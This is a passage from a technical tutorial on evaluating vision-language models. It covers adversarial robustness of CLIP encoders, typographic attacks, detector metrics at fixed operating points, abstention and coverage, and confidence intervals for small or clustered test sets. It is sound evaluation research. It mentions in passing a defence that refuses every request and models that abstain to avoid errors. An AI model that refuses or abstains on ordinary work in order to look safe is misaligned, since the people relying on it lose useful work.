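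If several attacks are available, the evaluator should run them all and count an image as correct only if the model is right under every one. The resulting score is still an upper bound on robust accuracy, but a tighter one than any single attack gives.

### Training against attacks, and what it costs

The main alternative to a test-time defence is to train the image encoder on attacked images. "Robust CLIP" is the name for CLIP encoders that researchers have fine-tuned in this way. In the method of Schlarmann and colleagues, called FARE, each training step searches for the change that moves the image's vector furthest and then adjusts the encoder to undo the movement:

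$$\min_{\phi} \sum_{i} \max_{\|z - x_i\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon} \|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{orig}}(x_i)\|_2^2$$

Here $\phi$ is the new encoder, $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ the original one, and $z$ the attacked version of image $x_i$. An older method, TeCoA, trains the encoder to give attacked ImageNet pictures their correct labels. Schlarmann and colleagues compared both with the original CLIP encoder, using a training limit of 4/255:

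| Test | Original CLIP | FARE | TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 classification sets, attacked at 4/255 | 0.0% | 32.4% | 31.9% |
| 13 classification sets, clean | 73.1% | 61.1% | 54.2% |
| VQAv2 in LLaVA, attacked at 4/255 | 0.0% | 30.5% | 31.7% |
| VQAv2 in LLaVA, clean | 74.5% | 68.3% | 63.2% |
| Questions about text in images (TextVQA), clean | 37.1% | 27.6% | 20.7% |
| "Is this object in the picture?" (POPE), F1 score | 84.5 | 76.3 | 72.2 |

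Retraining the image encoder with FARE lowered LLaVA's clean score by about 8% on VQAv2 but 26% on TextVQA. The original and retrained encoders share one architecture, and the rest of LLaVA stays the same in these tests, so the losses come from the retraining. The loss may be larger on TextVQA because an encoder trained to disregard small pixel changes also disregards fine detail such as small print.

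Jia and colleagues looked for this kind of side effect in their audit of April 2026, which covered 22 models, including ordinary CLIP, six robust CLIP encoders, SigLIP2 and BLIP2. None of their three kinds of test image involves a search over pixels:

- *Text placed in images.* RTA-100 has 1,000 photographs of objects with a misleading printed or handwritten label attached, as if somebody had stuck a note reading "cat" on the dog. A second set has wrong class names added digitally to ImageNet photographs.
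- *ImageNet-A*, the photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified.
- *Language-induced examples.* A genetic algorithm searched for descriptions, such as one of two green dogs in clothes stretching on a foggy day, from which an image generator produces pictures that a classifier gets wrong. The classification test used 1,000 pictures of ten kinds of animal.

Robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most of these tests, although the two were comparable on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Its accuracy was 31.6% on RTA-100 and 34.2% on ImageNet-A. Ordinary CLIP also did poorly on the language-induced pictures, scoring 38.25% where guessing would give 10%. SigLIP2 did best on nearly all the sets.

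It isn't surprising that the training failed to help, because a sticker changes colour values by far more than the 4 levels the encoder learned to resist. Heat maps of the image regions that influenced the answer were smoother for robust CLIP than for CLIP, but robust CLIP was still sensitive to the text. Its worse performance here and its losses on clean images in the table above both suggest that the training also removed something useful.

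The audit is less conclusive about the size of the effect. It compares whole families, and its robust CLIP encoders outnumber its ordinary ones, so differences in architecture could account for part of the gap. Jia and colleagues used CLIP itself to measure whether each language-induced picture still resembled the intended animal, and the image generator could have caused some of the errors.

The question-answering results are even harder to attribute to the image encoder, because SigLIP2 was tested as part of PaLiGemma2, a recent VLM, while the CLIP encoders fed an older question-answering system. BLIP2 was tested on question answering but not on classification, and the versions built on the language model FLAN-T5 held up better than those built on OPT. However, only one BLIP2 model, an OPT version, received worked examples in its prompt. A cleaner test would compare a robust encoder with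 the exact encoder it was derived from, using the same system and the same questions.

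## Why report precision and recall at a fixed operating point?

Most robustness tests of VLMs report accuracy, which suits a multiple-choice benchmark. But many people use a VLM as a *detector*, to find the few images in a stream that somebody must act on, such as X-rays with a fracture. Nearly every image in such a stream is a negative, so accuracy mostly measures how often the model classifies negatives correctly.

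Suppose a photo service wants to find pictures of dogs, and 100 of its 10,000 pictures contain one, a prevalence of 1%. A program that never flags anything is 99% accurate. A VLM with 90% recall and a false-positive rate (FPR) of 5% flags 90 of the dog pictures and 495 others, so it is 94.95% accurate. With an FPR of 1% it would be 98.91% accurate, still slightly less accurate than the program that flags nothing.

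Accuracy gives this result because it treats a missed dog and a false alarm as equally bad. The detector finds 90 dogs but raises 99 false alarms, so it makes 9 fewer correct decisions than flagging nothing would. A user who would rather look through ten wrong pictures than miss one dog should count a false alarm as a tenth of a miss. With that weighting, the balance is 90 − 9.9 = 80.1, and the detector is clearly worth having. *Net benefit* is this weighted balance divided by the number of cases. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends reporting net benefit or a similar measure of clinical utility.

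### Precision depends on prevalence

Let $r$ be recall, $f$ the FPR and $\pi$ the prevalence. Out of $N$ images, $\pi N$ are positives, and the detector flags $r\pi N$ of them. The other $(1-\pi)N$ are negatives, and it flags $f(1-\pi)N$ of those. Dividing the flagged positives by all flagged images cancels $N$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

| Recall | FPR | Prevalence | Precision |
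|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 50% | 94.7% |
| 90% | 5% | 10% | 66.7% |
| 90% | 5% | 1% | 15.4% |
| 100% | 5% | 1% | 16.8% |
| 90% | 1% | 1% | 47.6% |

The first three rows describe the same detector. On a balanced test set, 18 of every 19 pictures it flags contain a dog, but at the photo service only 2 of every 13 do.

The formula is easier to use as odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1 - \text{precision}} = \frac{r}{f} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

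Precision depends on the detector only through the ratio $r/f$, which is 18 in the first three rows. At 1% prevalence there are 99 negatives for every positive, so half of a detector's flags are right only if its ratio is 99. At 90% recall, this requires an FPR of about 0.9%, and 90% precision would require about 0.1%. Improving recall hardly helps. At an FPR of 5%, even a detector that found every dog would reach only 16.8% precision.

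Anyone who measures precision on a balanced test set must therefore recompute it for the prevalence in actual use. If a paper gives only precision $p$ and recall, the reader can first recover the FPR from the prevalence $\pi_t$ of the test set:

$$f = r \cdot \frac{\pi_t}{1-\pi_t} \cdot \frac{1-p}{p}$$

A detector with 90% recall and 94.7% precision on a balanced test set has a false positive rate of about 5%. If the prevalence in deployment is unknown, the evaluator can report precision at several prevalences. At a prevalence of 0.1%, this detector's precision would be 1.8%.

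The calculation assumes that recall and FPR stay the same in use. Even at a fixed threshold, they can change if the positives or negatives differ from those in the test set. If the test negatives are all foxes and wolves, but the service mostly stores pictures of meals and sunsets, the FPR in use will probably be lower.

### Which error rate to fix

An evaluator usually fixes one quantity and reports another. Take again the invented dog detector with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.2.

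- *Recall at a set FPR* is 80% at an FPR of 5%. It suits uses in which false alarms are the main constraint. According to Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl (2023), in *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?*, experts on antivirus software put the tolerable FPR at around one in 10,000 or lower.
- *Precision at a set recall* suits uses in which misses are the main constraint and the user wants to know how many flagged images will be wrong. At 95% recall it falls from about 35% to 4.6% if one picture in a hundred shows a dog instead of one in ten, so the report has to state the prevalence.
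- *FPR at 95% recall* is 20%. It describes the same point without depending on prevalence.

Some users instead have a fixed amount of time. A security officer who can investigate only $k$ cases a day cares about precision among the $k$ highest-scoring cases, which Škvára and colleagues also discuss as a measure.

FPR at 95% recall is a standard measure in research on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, including detection with CLIP. An OOD detector separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones, and either group could be the positive class. In Dimitrić, Risojević and Simić (2023), *Nearest Neighbor Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Remote Sensing Scene Classification*, the positives are the familiar images. The researchers trained ResNet-50 on aerial and satellite images of 27 urban classes and tested whether it could recognise 18 rural classes as unfamiliar. One version of the detector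 used the highest label probability as the score. When it accepted 95% of the urban images as familiar, it also accepted 54.0% of the rural ones, which is its FPR.

The detector caught 46% of the rural images and raised false alarms on 5% of the urban ones. At these rates, if one incoming image in a hundred were rural, about 8.5% of the detector's alarms would be correct. A reader who took the rural images to be the positives would instead think that it caught 95% of them and raised false alarms on 54% of the urban images. Papers on OOD detection therefore need to say which class is positive.

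### What AUROC conceals

The same detector had an AUROC of 92.0%, which sounds much better than an FPR of 54.0%. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, give a formula that helps explain the difference:

$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{t \sim f(x) \mid y=1}\big[\text{FPR}(t)\big]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's score. The formula equals one minus the average FPR when the threshold is set at each positive's score in turn. Very different detectors can have the same average. Suppose detector A scores half the dogs above every non-dog picture and ranks each remaining dog below 20% of the non-dog pictures. Detector B ranks every dog below 10% of the non-dog pictures.

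| | AUROC | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.90 | 50% | 50% |
| Detector B | 0.90 | 0% | 100% |

Someone who can tolerate few false alarms needs A and would find B useless, while someone who must not miss a dog and has time to check many pictures needs B.

This also happens with real detectors. When Dimitrić and colleagues added image augmentation to the training recipe behind the 54.0% result, AUROC fell slightly, from 92.0% to 91.3%, but the FPR at 95% recall improved to 49.6%. They also tested a detector that scores images by their distance from the nearest training images. On ordinary photographs, which were unfamiliar to this classifier, using 200 neighbours instead of 2 lowered AUROC from 99.1% to 97.0% and raised the FPR from 3.5% to 18.2%.

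Škvára and colleagues argue that AUROC gives weight to many thresholds that a practitioner would never use. They found that versions of AUROC restricted to or weighted towards low FPRs seem to match practitioners' needs better. They tested anomaly detectors in general, not VLMs. They also found that no measure based on labelled anomalies is informative if the anomalies used for validation differ from those in the test set, so a better measure doesn't make up for unrepresentative anomalies.

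### The case for threshold-free measures

Defenders of AUROC point out that the developer of a public benchmark doesn't know who will use a model or how much harm its errors will do. Fixing the FPR at 1% is then arbitrary and could favour one detector over another for no good reason. McDermott and colleagues show that swapping a positive with a negative ranked just above it raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking. They consider this the right behaviour when the evaluation isn't for a particular use.

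AUROC also has practical advantages. It doesn't change with prevalence if the kinds of positives and negatives stay the same, and it uses the whole ranking, whereas recall at a very low FPR may depend on a handful of high-scoring negatives. It can also distinguish a badly placed threshold from a model that can't do the task, as it did for MedGemma-27B on chest X-rays. The 2024 medical guidance lists AUROC as an essential metric.

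These are good reasons to report AUROC, but it doesn't replace the error rates at a fixed operating point. A developer comparing general-purpose models can reasonably start with AUROC. Once the use is known, the evaluator can fix the operating point and report AUROC as supporting information.

Some researchers instead use the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) because they believe it is better when positives are rare, but McDermott and colleagues dispute this. AUPRC rewards corrections near the top of the ranking more than corrections lower down, which suits a user who most needs to avoid false alarms, whether positives are rare or common. *Resolving power* (2023) adds that estimates of the precision-recall curve are imprecise when the sample is small and positives are rare. AUPRC also changes with the share of positives in the test set, so values from different sets aren't comparable.

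Pooling images from several sources creates another problem for AUPRC. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly made whichever change to the ranking most improved the chosen measure. Optimising AUPRC mainly helped the group with more positives, and in the more realistic version of the simulation it made the ranking within the other group worse. Optimising AUROC helped both groups. Their results on real tabular data were mixed when the groups had similar prevalences and closer to the theory when these differed more. A VLM test that pools photographs and thermal images could have the same problem if one type contains many more positives.

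### What F1 is good for

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall at one threshold:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where TP, FP and FN count the true positives, false positives and false negatives. True negatives don't appear, so a detector gets no credit for passing thousands of easy pictures. The program that never flags anything scores 0, although it is 99% accurate. F1 is therefore a useful quick check when positives are rare and both kinds of error matter.

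F1 doesn't show which kind of error is the problem. A dog detector with 90% recall and 15.4% precision has an F1 of 0.26, and so does one with 15.4% recall and 90% precision. The first returns hundreds of wrong pictures, while the second misses most of the dogs. F1 also depends on prevalence, because precision does, so the first detector would score 0.92 on a balanced set.

A model can also get a high F1 on a balanced set by always answering "yes". If half the correct answers are "yes", this gives 50% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 66.7%. POPE, the test of whether a named object is in the picture, is balanced this way, so LLaVA's F1 of 72.2% with the TeCoA encoder is only about 5.5 points above what it would get by always answering "yes".

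The 2024 medical guidance is especially critical of F1, the only one of the 32 measures it assessed that fails both of its criteria. The first is that a measure should be *proper*, meaning that its expected value is best when the model uses the correct probabilities. The second is that it should either be purely statistical or correctly account for the costs of errors. The guidance also calls all classification measures improper at most clinically relevant thresholds, which would seem to include precision and recall. This objection matters less once the FPR is fixed, because nobody can then raise recall just by lowering the threshold, and users can see from recall and the FPR together what errors to expect.

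### Getting a score from a written answer

A model that writes only "yes" or "no" has one operating point. To change it, the evaluator needs a score for each image. Only the order of the images matters, so the score doesn't have to be a believable probability. MedGemma-27B's threshold of 0.005 for normal chest X-rays was useful, even though a probability of 0.005 would mean "yes" was unlikely.

The *probability of the yes token*, normalised as in the tests of MedGemma-27B, usually gives the most fine-grained score and takes one run per image. But some providers return only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. If "no" is almost certain, "yes" may be missing from that list, and all such images then get the same score. When a model reasons at length before answering, its reasoning may already have determined the answer, so the probability can be close to 0 or 1 even if the reasoning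 could easily have reached the opposite conclusion.

*Stated confidence* works with any model. The evaluator asks the model to give an answer and rate its confidence in it from 0 to 100. But the rating is generated text like the rest of the answer, and models tend to repeat a few round values, such as 90 and 95. The wording of the request can also change the rating.

*Repeated sampling* means asking the same question several times with random generation switched on and taking the share of "yes" answers. Unlike a single yes-token probability, this score covers different courses of reasoning, but it takes more compute and is noisy. If a model would say "yes" to an image 70% of the time, ten runs will often give a score anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9. If the evaluator can read token probabilities, averaging the yes-token probability over the runs gives a finer score than counting answers.

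### When a 1% FPR is unreachable

Ten runs can produce only eleven different scores, and stated confidence may produce fewer. Many images then share a score, and a threshold has to flag all of them or none. In this invented example, a model states its confidence that a picture shows a dog:

| Stated confidence | Dogs (100) | Other pictures (1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 70 | 30 |
| 90 | 20 | 40 |
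| 10 | 10 | 930 |

Flagging only the pictures that score 95 gives 70% recall at an FPR of 3%, and any higher threshold flags nothing. No threshold gives an FPR of 1%, although the AUROC is 0.93 if a tie counts as half a correct ranking. Recall also depends on whether the software flags scores *above* the threshold or scores *at or above* it. With a threshold of 95, recall is 0% under the first rule and 70% under the second.

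Škvára and colleagues interpolate between neighbouring points because an FPR measured on a finite set changes in steps. In the example, interpolation gives a recall of about 23% at an FPR of 1%. A user could get this result by flagging a random third of the pictures scored 95, but few would want to run a detector that way. It is clearer to report the points the detector can reach, here 70% recall at 3% FPR, and to say that a 1% FPR would require a finer score.

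Too few negatives cause a similar problem even if every score is different. With 50 negatives, the measured FPR can be 0% or 2% but nothing in between.

### Counting only the detections that disappear

Tests of how a detector responds to altered images sometimes use a one-sided success rate:

$$\frac{\text{positives flagged when clean and unflagged after the change}}{\text{positives flagged when clean}}$$

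*Old Tricks, New Models*, a July 2026 audit of commercial image moderation by Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, uses a measure of this kind. Tracking which flags disappear after images are changed separates one effect of the change from errors the detector already made on clean images. But a detector that flags everything gets a perfect score, because none of its flags disappear.

The one-sided rate can also favor less extreme detectors. Suppose two detectors each flag 90 of 100 dogs on clean images. After blurring, detector C flags 72 of those 90 and no other dogs, with an FPR of 1%. Detector D flags all 100 blurred dogs, but also 60% of the blurred pictures without a dog. The one-sided rate is 20% for C and 0% for D, which makes D look more robust, but at 1% prevalence, precision on blurred pictures is 42% for C and under 2% for D. D may be flagging most unclear images, whether or not they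 show a dog.

The rate can also overstate the harm. Any change that nudges scores at random will push some flagged images below the threshold and some unflagged ones above it, but the rate counts only the images that drop below.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, raise the same concern about defences for language models. A defence that refuses every request is safe but useless, so its evaluation must also measure usefulness. For an image detector, measuring usefulness requires transformed negatives. The evaluator applies the same changes, at the same severities, to pictures with and without a dog, keeps the threshold fixed, and reports recall and FPR on both the clean images and the altered copies. If only the dog pictures were blurred, a program that detected blur would get a perfect score.

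### Models that may decline to answer

A model allowed to abstain can avoid errors by rarely answering, so its error rate means little without its *coverage*, the share of inputs it answers.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which defenders would submit image classifiers that answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers would have full access to each model and could submit any image, not only slightly altered photographs. A defence would fail if it confidently misclassified even one image that all the human judges had placed in the other class. The first defence to survive 90 days would win the large prize.

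Their coverage rule applies only to a private set of clean images, and they state it in three ways that aren't equivalent. In the main text, a model must reach 80% accuracy on this set. In one part of the appendix, it may abstain on at most 20% of the set, and in another, it must be perfectly accurate on 80% of it. A model that answers every clean image and gets 15% of them wrong meets the first two requirements. If the third refers to the 80% of images on which the model is most confident, the model meets it only if all its errors are in the other 20%.

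Models are not penalized for abstaining on any other image. This makes sense for a contest about confident mistakes, and in applications where the system can ask its user to confirm. But a model could abstain on every blurred photograph and still qualify, so a test of ordinary robustness also needs a minimum coverage on transformed copies.

The contest began with a warm-up against fixed attacks. Its project page, also called *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, reports accuracy at 80% coverage. An ordinary ResNet scored 100% on clean images and 1.6% under one of the pixel attacks. In December 2019, an entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato scored 100% on the clean images and under every attack. Brown and colleagues had warned against drawing strong conclusions from such a result, and showed that adding random noise and rounding the model's outputs to 0 or 1 was enough to stop both pixel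 attacks in the warm-up.

In April 2020 the organisers wrote that they were verifying the entry and preparing to launch the full contest. A July 2024 copy of the page on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, has the same notice and lists no winner of the full contest. It shows that the code was last changed in September 2020. The recorded outcome is a claimed solution to the warm-up, which is not evidence that any model could withstand unrestricted attacks.

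If a detector can abstain, the evaluator also has to decide how to count the positives it abstains on. Suppose it flags 60 of 100 pictures of dogs, passes 5 as containing no dog, and abstains on 35. Its recall is 92% if the abstentions are excluded and 60% if they are counted as misses. If a person reviews every abstention without error, the combined system's recall is 95%, and the report should then also state how many pictures without a dog the reviewer has to look at.

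## How much can a small validation set show?

Suppose one model answers 47 of 50 validation questions correctly and another answers 40 of 40. The 95% Wilson interval, a confidence interval for proportions, is about 84% to 98% for the first model and about 91% to 100% for the second. Both models could be 95% accurate over an unlimited supply of similar questions, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the second model is better.

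### Two formulas for the same score

The usual textbook interval, called the normal or Wald interval, is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the observed accuracy and $n$ the number of items. The square root is the *standard error*, the typical distance between an observed score and the true one. For 47 of 50 the formula gives 87.4% to 100.6%, and an accuracy above 100% is impossible. For 40 of 40 it gives 100% to 100%, because $1-\hat{p}$ is zero. The formula estimates the uncertainty from the errors in the sample, so a sample without errors appears to leave no uncertainty at all.

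Wilson's method calculates the standard error from each candidate value of the true accuracy $p$ instead. It keeps every $p$ for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors:

$$|\hat{p} - p| \leq 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 40 of 40, squaring both sides and dividing by $1-p$ leaves $1 - p \leq 3.84\,p/40$, so $p$ must be at least 40/43.84, or 91.2%. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, gives the general solution, with $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval:

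$$\frac{n\hat{p} + z^2/2}{n + z^2} \pm \frac{z}{n + z^2}\sqrt{n\hat{p}(1-\hat{p}) + \frac{z^2}{4}}$$

The first term, the midpoint of the interval, is the accuracy the evaluator would get after adding about four items to the sample, half of them right and half wrong. The addition matters a lot when the sample has 40 items and hardly at all when it has 4,000.

An alternative, the Clopper-Pearson interval, guarantees at least 95% coverage. This means that at least 95% of intervals computed this way contain the true value, but they are often wider than necessary. For 47 of 50, the interval runs from about 83% to 99%.

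### When is the normal formula good enough?

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used simulation to measure how often several types of confidence interval contain the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and generated 200 datasets for each accuracy at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. With 100 items, nominal 95% intervals from the normal formula, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples, contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the data many times and takes the middle 95% of the resulting scores, also fell short. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian intervals came close to the nominal rate even on small datasets.

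The 92.5% figure is an average over all levels of accuracy, and the normal interval's coverage is lower for highly accurate models. With 100 items and a true accuracy of 95%, the binomial distribution gives coverage of about 88% for the normal interval and 97% for Wilson's. In Anglin's simulations with fewer than 50 items and high accuracy, the normal interval's coverage was often below 90% and sometimes 60% or lower.

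In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends the normal formula for tests with many questions. It works for fractional scores as well as right-or-wrong ones, and extends easily to related questions and to comparisons of two models. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the measure is complicated.

If a model gets 900 of 1,000 items right, the normal interval for its accuracy is 88.1% to 91.9% and the Wilson interval is 88.0% to 91.7%, so the choice of formula is unimportant at that size. Bowyer and colleagues accept the normal formula for thousands of items, but they object that nobody can say in advance how many are enough, and that large benchmarks often consist of small subtasks whose scores people report separately. For a single accuracy, Wilson's interval is about as easy to compute and works for both small and large test sets, so there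 is little reason to use anything else.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated tests with fewer than 100 items and also recommends the Wilson interval for a single right-or-wrong score. The choice is harder for other measures. For comparing two models on the same items, Arawjo found that an older method by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues, which deteriorated beyond about 125 items.

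### The sample behind a recall figure

For recall, $n$ is the number of positives, not the number of images. If 1% of the pictures in a 1,000-picture validation set show dogs, $n$ is 10. A detector that finds nine of them has a recall of 90%, with a Wilson interval from 60% to 98%. For precision, $n$ is the number of pictures the detector flags.

Anglin calculated how many cases are needed for a confidence interval of a given width. With a method closely related to Wilson's and an expected recall of 90%, a 95% interval that extends at most 5 points on either side requires 145 positives. At 1% prevalence, a random sample would need about 14,500 images to contain that many. It is cheaper to collect positives and negatives separately, estimate recall and false positive rate from the two groups, and calculate precision for the prevalence expected in use.

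F1 combines precision and recall, so formulas for a single proportion don't apply to it. Anglin suggests adding one imaginary case to each of the four counts (true and false positives, true and false negatives) before running a bootstrap. In simulations with 10% prevalence and 30 to 100 items, the ordinary bootstrap rarely reached 90% coverage, while the adjusted version almost always had about 95% coverage.

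### What zero false positives can prove

Suppose a detector flags none of the negatives in a test. If its true FPR is $f$, the chance of this happening with $n$ independent negatives is $(1-f)^n$. To support the claim that the FPR is below $f$ at 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%:

$$(1-f)^n \leq 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)}$$

| FPR to rule out | Negatives needed, with no false positive |
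|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If there are zero errors in $n$ trials, the upper limit on the error rate is about $3/n$. This limit is one-sided, so the whole 5% risk is that the true rate lies above it. With a two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval, ruling out an FPR of 1% takes 368 negatives with no false positives.

These sample sizes are minimums. One false positive raises the number of negatives needed to show an FPR below 1% from 299 to 473. A detector whose true FPR is below the limit can also easily fail the test. If its true FPR is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of producing no false positives on 299 negatives. At 0.1%, the chance is 74%. An evaluator who expects a detector to be only slightly better than required should plan for many more negatives and allow some false positives.

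### A threshold is also an estimate

An evaluator who wants an FPR of 1% might run the detector on 200 negatives and put the threshold at the second-highest score. Two of the 200 then score at or above it, which is exactly 1%. This figure is no evidence that the detector's FPR is 1%, because the evaluator chose the threshold to produce it.

To find the likely range of the true FPR, imagine ranking all possible negatives by score. The true FPR is above $x$ if fewer than two of the 200 sampled negatives come from the top share $x$ of that ranking. The probability of this is

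$$P(\text{FPR} > x) = (1-x)^{200} + 200\,x\,(1-x)^{199}$$

The result is 40% for $x$ = 1% and 9% for $x$ = 2%. The central 95% of the distribution runs from about 0.1% to 2.8%.

This range matters to users because, at 1% prevalence and 90% recall, precision is about 88% if the true FPR is at the low end and 25% if it is at the high end. In practice, recall would also change, since a lower threshold flags more positives as well as more negatives.

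More negatives narrow the range. With 10,000 negatives and the threshold at the 100th-highest score, the true FPR would lie between about 0.8% and 1.2%. An evaluator with fewer images can instead choose a conservative threshold. If the threshold is the highest score among 299 negatives, or the second-highest among 473, the true FPR is below 1% with 95% confidence. This lowers recall, because the threshold is usually stricter than a true FPR of 1% requires. All these figures assume that no scores are tied and that future images come from the same source as the validation set.

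### Twenty copies of one photograph

The calculations so far also assume that the items are independent, but transformed copies of the same image aren't. If a model can't find the dog in a cluttered photograph, it will probably miss it in the blurred, darkened and compressed copies too.

The effect depends on the *intraclass correlation* $\rho$, which measures how alike the results are for copies of one base image. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results for different images, and 1 if a model gets either all the copies of an image right or all of them wrong. With $m$ copies of each base image, the *effective sample size*, the number of independent items that would give the same precision, is approximately

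$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + \rho(m-1)}$$

For 100 base images with 20 copies each and a correlation of 0.5, the denominator is 1 + 0.5 × 19 = 10.5, so the 2,000 copies carry as much information as about 190 independent items. If the model gets 80% of the copies right, the Wilson interval runs from 78% to 82% with $n$ = 2,000, but from 74% to 85% with the effective sample size.

Making more copies of each base image barely helps, because as $m$ grows the effective sample size approaches a limit of 200, the number of base images divided by $\rho$. Doubling the number of base images doubles the effective sample size.

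A correlation of 0.5 isn't unusually high. The flip rates that Saxena and colleagues report for Qwen3-VL-8B on MMBench imply a correlation of about 0.7 between its answers on a clean image and on an average copy. If the copies of an image correlate equally strongly with one another, the 115,577 copies in that half of VLM-RobustBench give about as much information as 1,240 independent items.

#### Errors by base image

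An evaluator doesn't have to estimate the correlation separately. *Clustered standard errors*, which Miller recommends for related questions, take it from the data:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{b} \Big(\sum_{k} (a_{bk} - \bar{a})\Big)^2}$$

Here $a_{bk}$ is the score on copy $k$ of base image $b$, and $\bar{a}$ is the average score over all $n$ copies. For each base image, the evaluator sums the differences between its copies' scores and the average, then squares the total. These differences mostly cancel when the copies' scores are unrelated, but they add up and increase the standard error when the model tends to succeed or fail on all copies of an image together. When Miller applied the formula to DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

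The other common method is to *resample by base image*. The evaluator randomly draws as many base images as the original set contains, with replacement, keeps all the copies of each one, and recalculates the score. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. This also works for F1 or AUROC.

Resampling individual copies would treat them as independent again. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) measured the effect of this kind of mistake in simulated tests of computer-operating agents, where each task scenario has several configurations and each configuration has several runs. Resampling only the runs gave nominal 95% intervals that contained the true score 17% of the time. Resampling the configurations as well raised coverage to 56%, and resampling the scenarios too raised it to 95%.

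Whether the evaluator should also resample the copies within each base image depends on how the copies were chosen. If every image has the same 20 planned transformations, it makes sense to keep them fixed, because they aren't a random sample. The interval then describes performance on those 20 transformations. If the copies are random draws, such as different patterns of snow, a second level of resampling can account for that variation.

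Both methods need enough base images. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors were too small in small datasets. In Anglin's simulations with 20 people who had each written about 30 texts, intervals from resampling by person contained the true value 91.7% of the time, even with an imaginary person added to steady the results. A Wilson-type interval that used the effective sample size and corrected for the small number of people contained it 94.7% of the time. The same would apply to 20 photographs with 30 copies each. Arawjo advises against most bootstrap intervals below 100 items.

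Repeated answers to one question form a cluster too. If a model's output is partly random, asking each question several times reduces the error from that randomness but not the error from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, a second answer to each question cuts the variance by a third, and further answers can't cut it by more than two thirds in total.

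### The same images, clean and transformed

Comparing a model's clean and transformed accuracy benefits from the connection between copies, because the difficulty of each image largely cancels out. If $h$ is the share of items with a harmful flip (right to wrong) and $g$ the share with a helpful one, the drop in accuracy is $h - g$ and its standard error is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{h + g - (h-g)^2}{n}}$$

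Items whose result stays the same add nothing to $h$ or $g$, so the uncertainty depends mainly on how many results change.

If a model scores 90% on 100 sharp photographs and 84% on blurred versions of them, with 8 harmful flips and 2 helpful ones, the paired interval for the 6-point drop is −0.1 to 12.1 points. Treating the two accuracies as coming from different photographs would widen the interval to −3.3 to 15.3. The Bonett-Price interval is safer with so few flips. It adds one to each count of flips and two to the number of photographs before applying the paired formula, which gives −0.7 to 12.4 points. The blur probably lowered accuracy, but 100 photographs aren't quite enough to establish that.

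A significance test that Arawjo recommends, McNemar's mid-p test, leads to the same conclusion. It looks only at the ten results that changed. If blur were as likely to help as to harm, each would be a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would have a probability of 6.5%. (The "mid-p" version counts only half the probability of the observed split.)

When each photograph has several altered copies, the evaluator can subtract the average score on the copies from the score on the original and treat these differences as the sample. This gives one number per photograph, so the correlation between copies no longer distorts the confidence interval.

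The paired formula also shows how large a test has to be. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, Miller's sample-size formula requires approximately

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,(h+g)}{\delta^2}$$

If 10% of the results change, a 3-point drop takes about 870 base images and a 1-point drop about 7,850.

### The best of ten

Picking the highest-scoring model introduces a bias that an ordinary confidence interval doesn't cover. Suppose ten models all have a true accuracy of 80% and are each tested on 100 items, which gives each score a standard error of 4 points. The highest of ten independent scores is on average about 1.5 standard errors above the truth, so the winner is expected to score about 86%, and its 6-point advantage would disappear on new images. Trying ten prompts or ten checkpoints on one model has the same effect. The excess grows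 to about 9 points with fifty candidates and shrinks to about 2 with ten candidates and 1,000 items.

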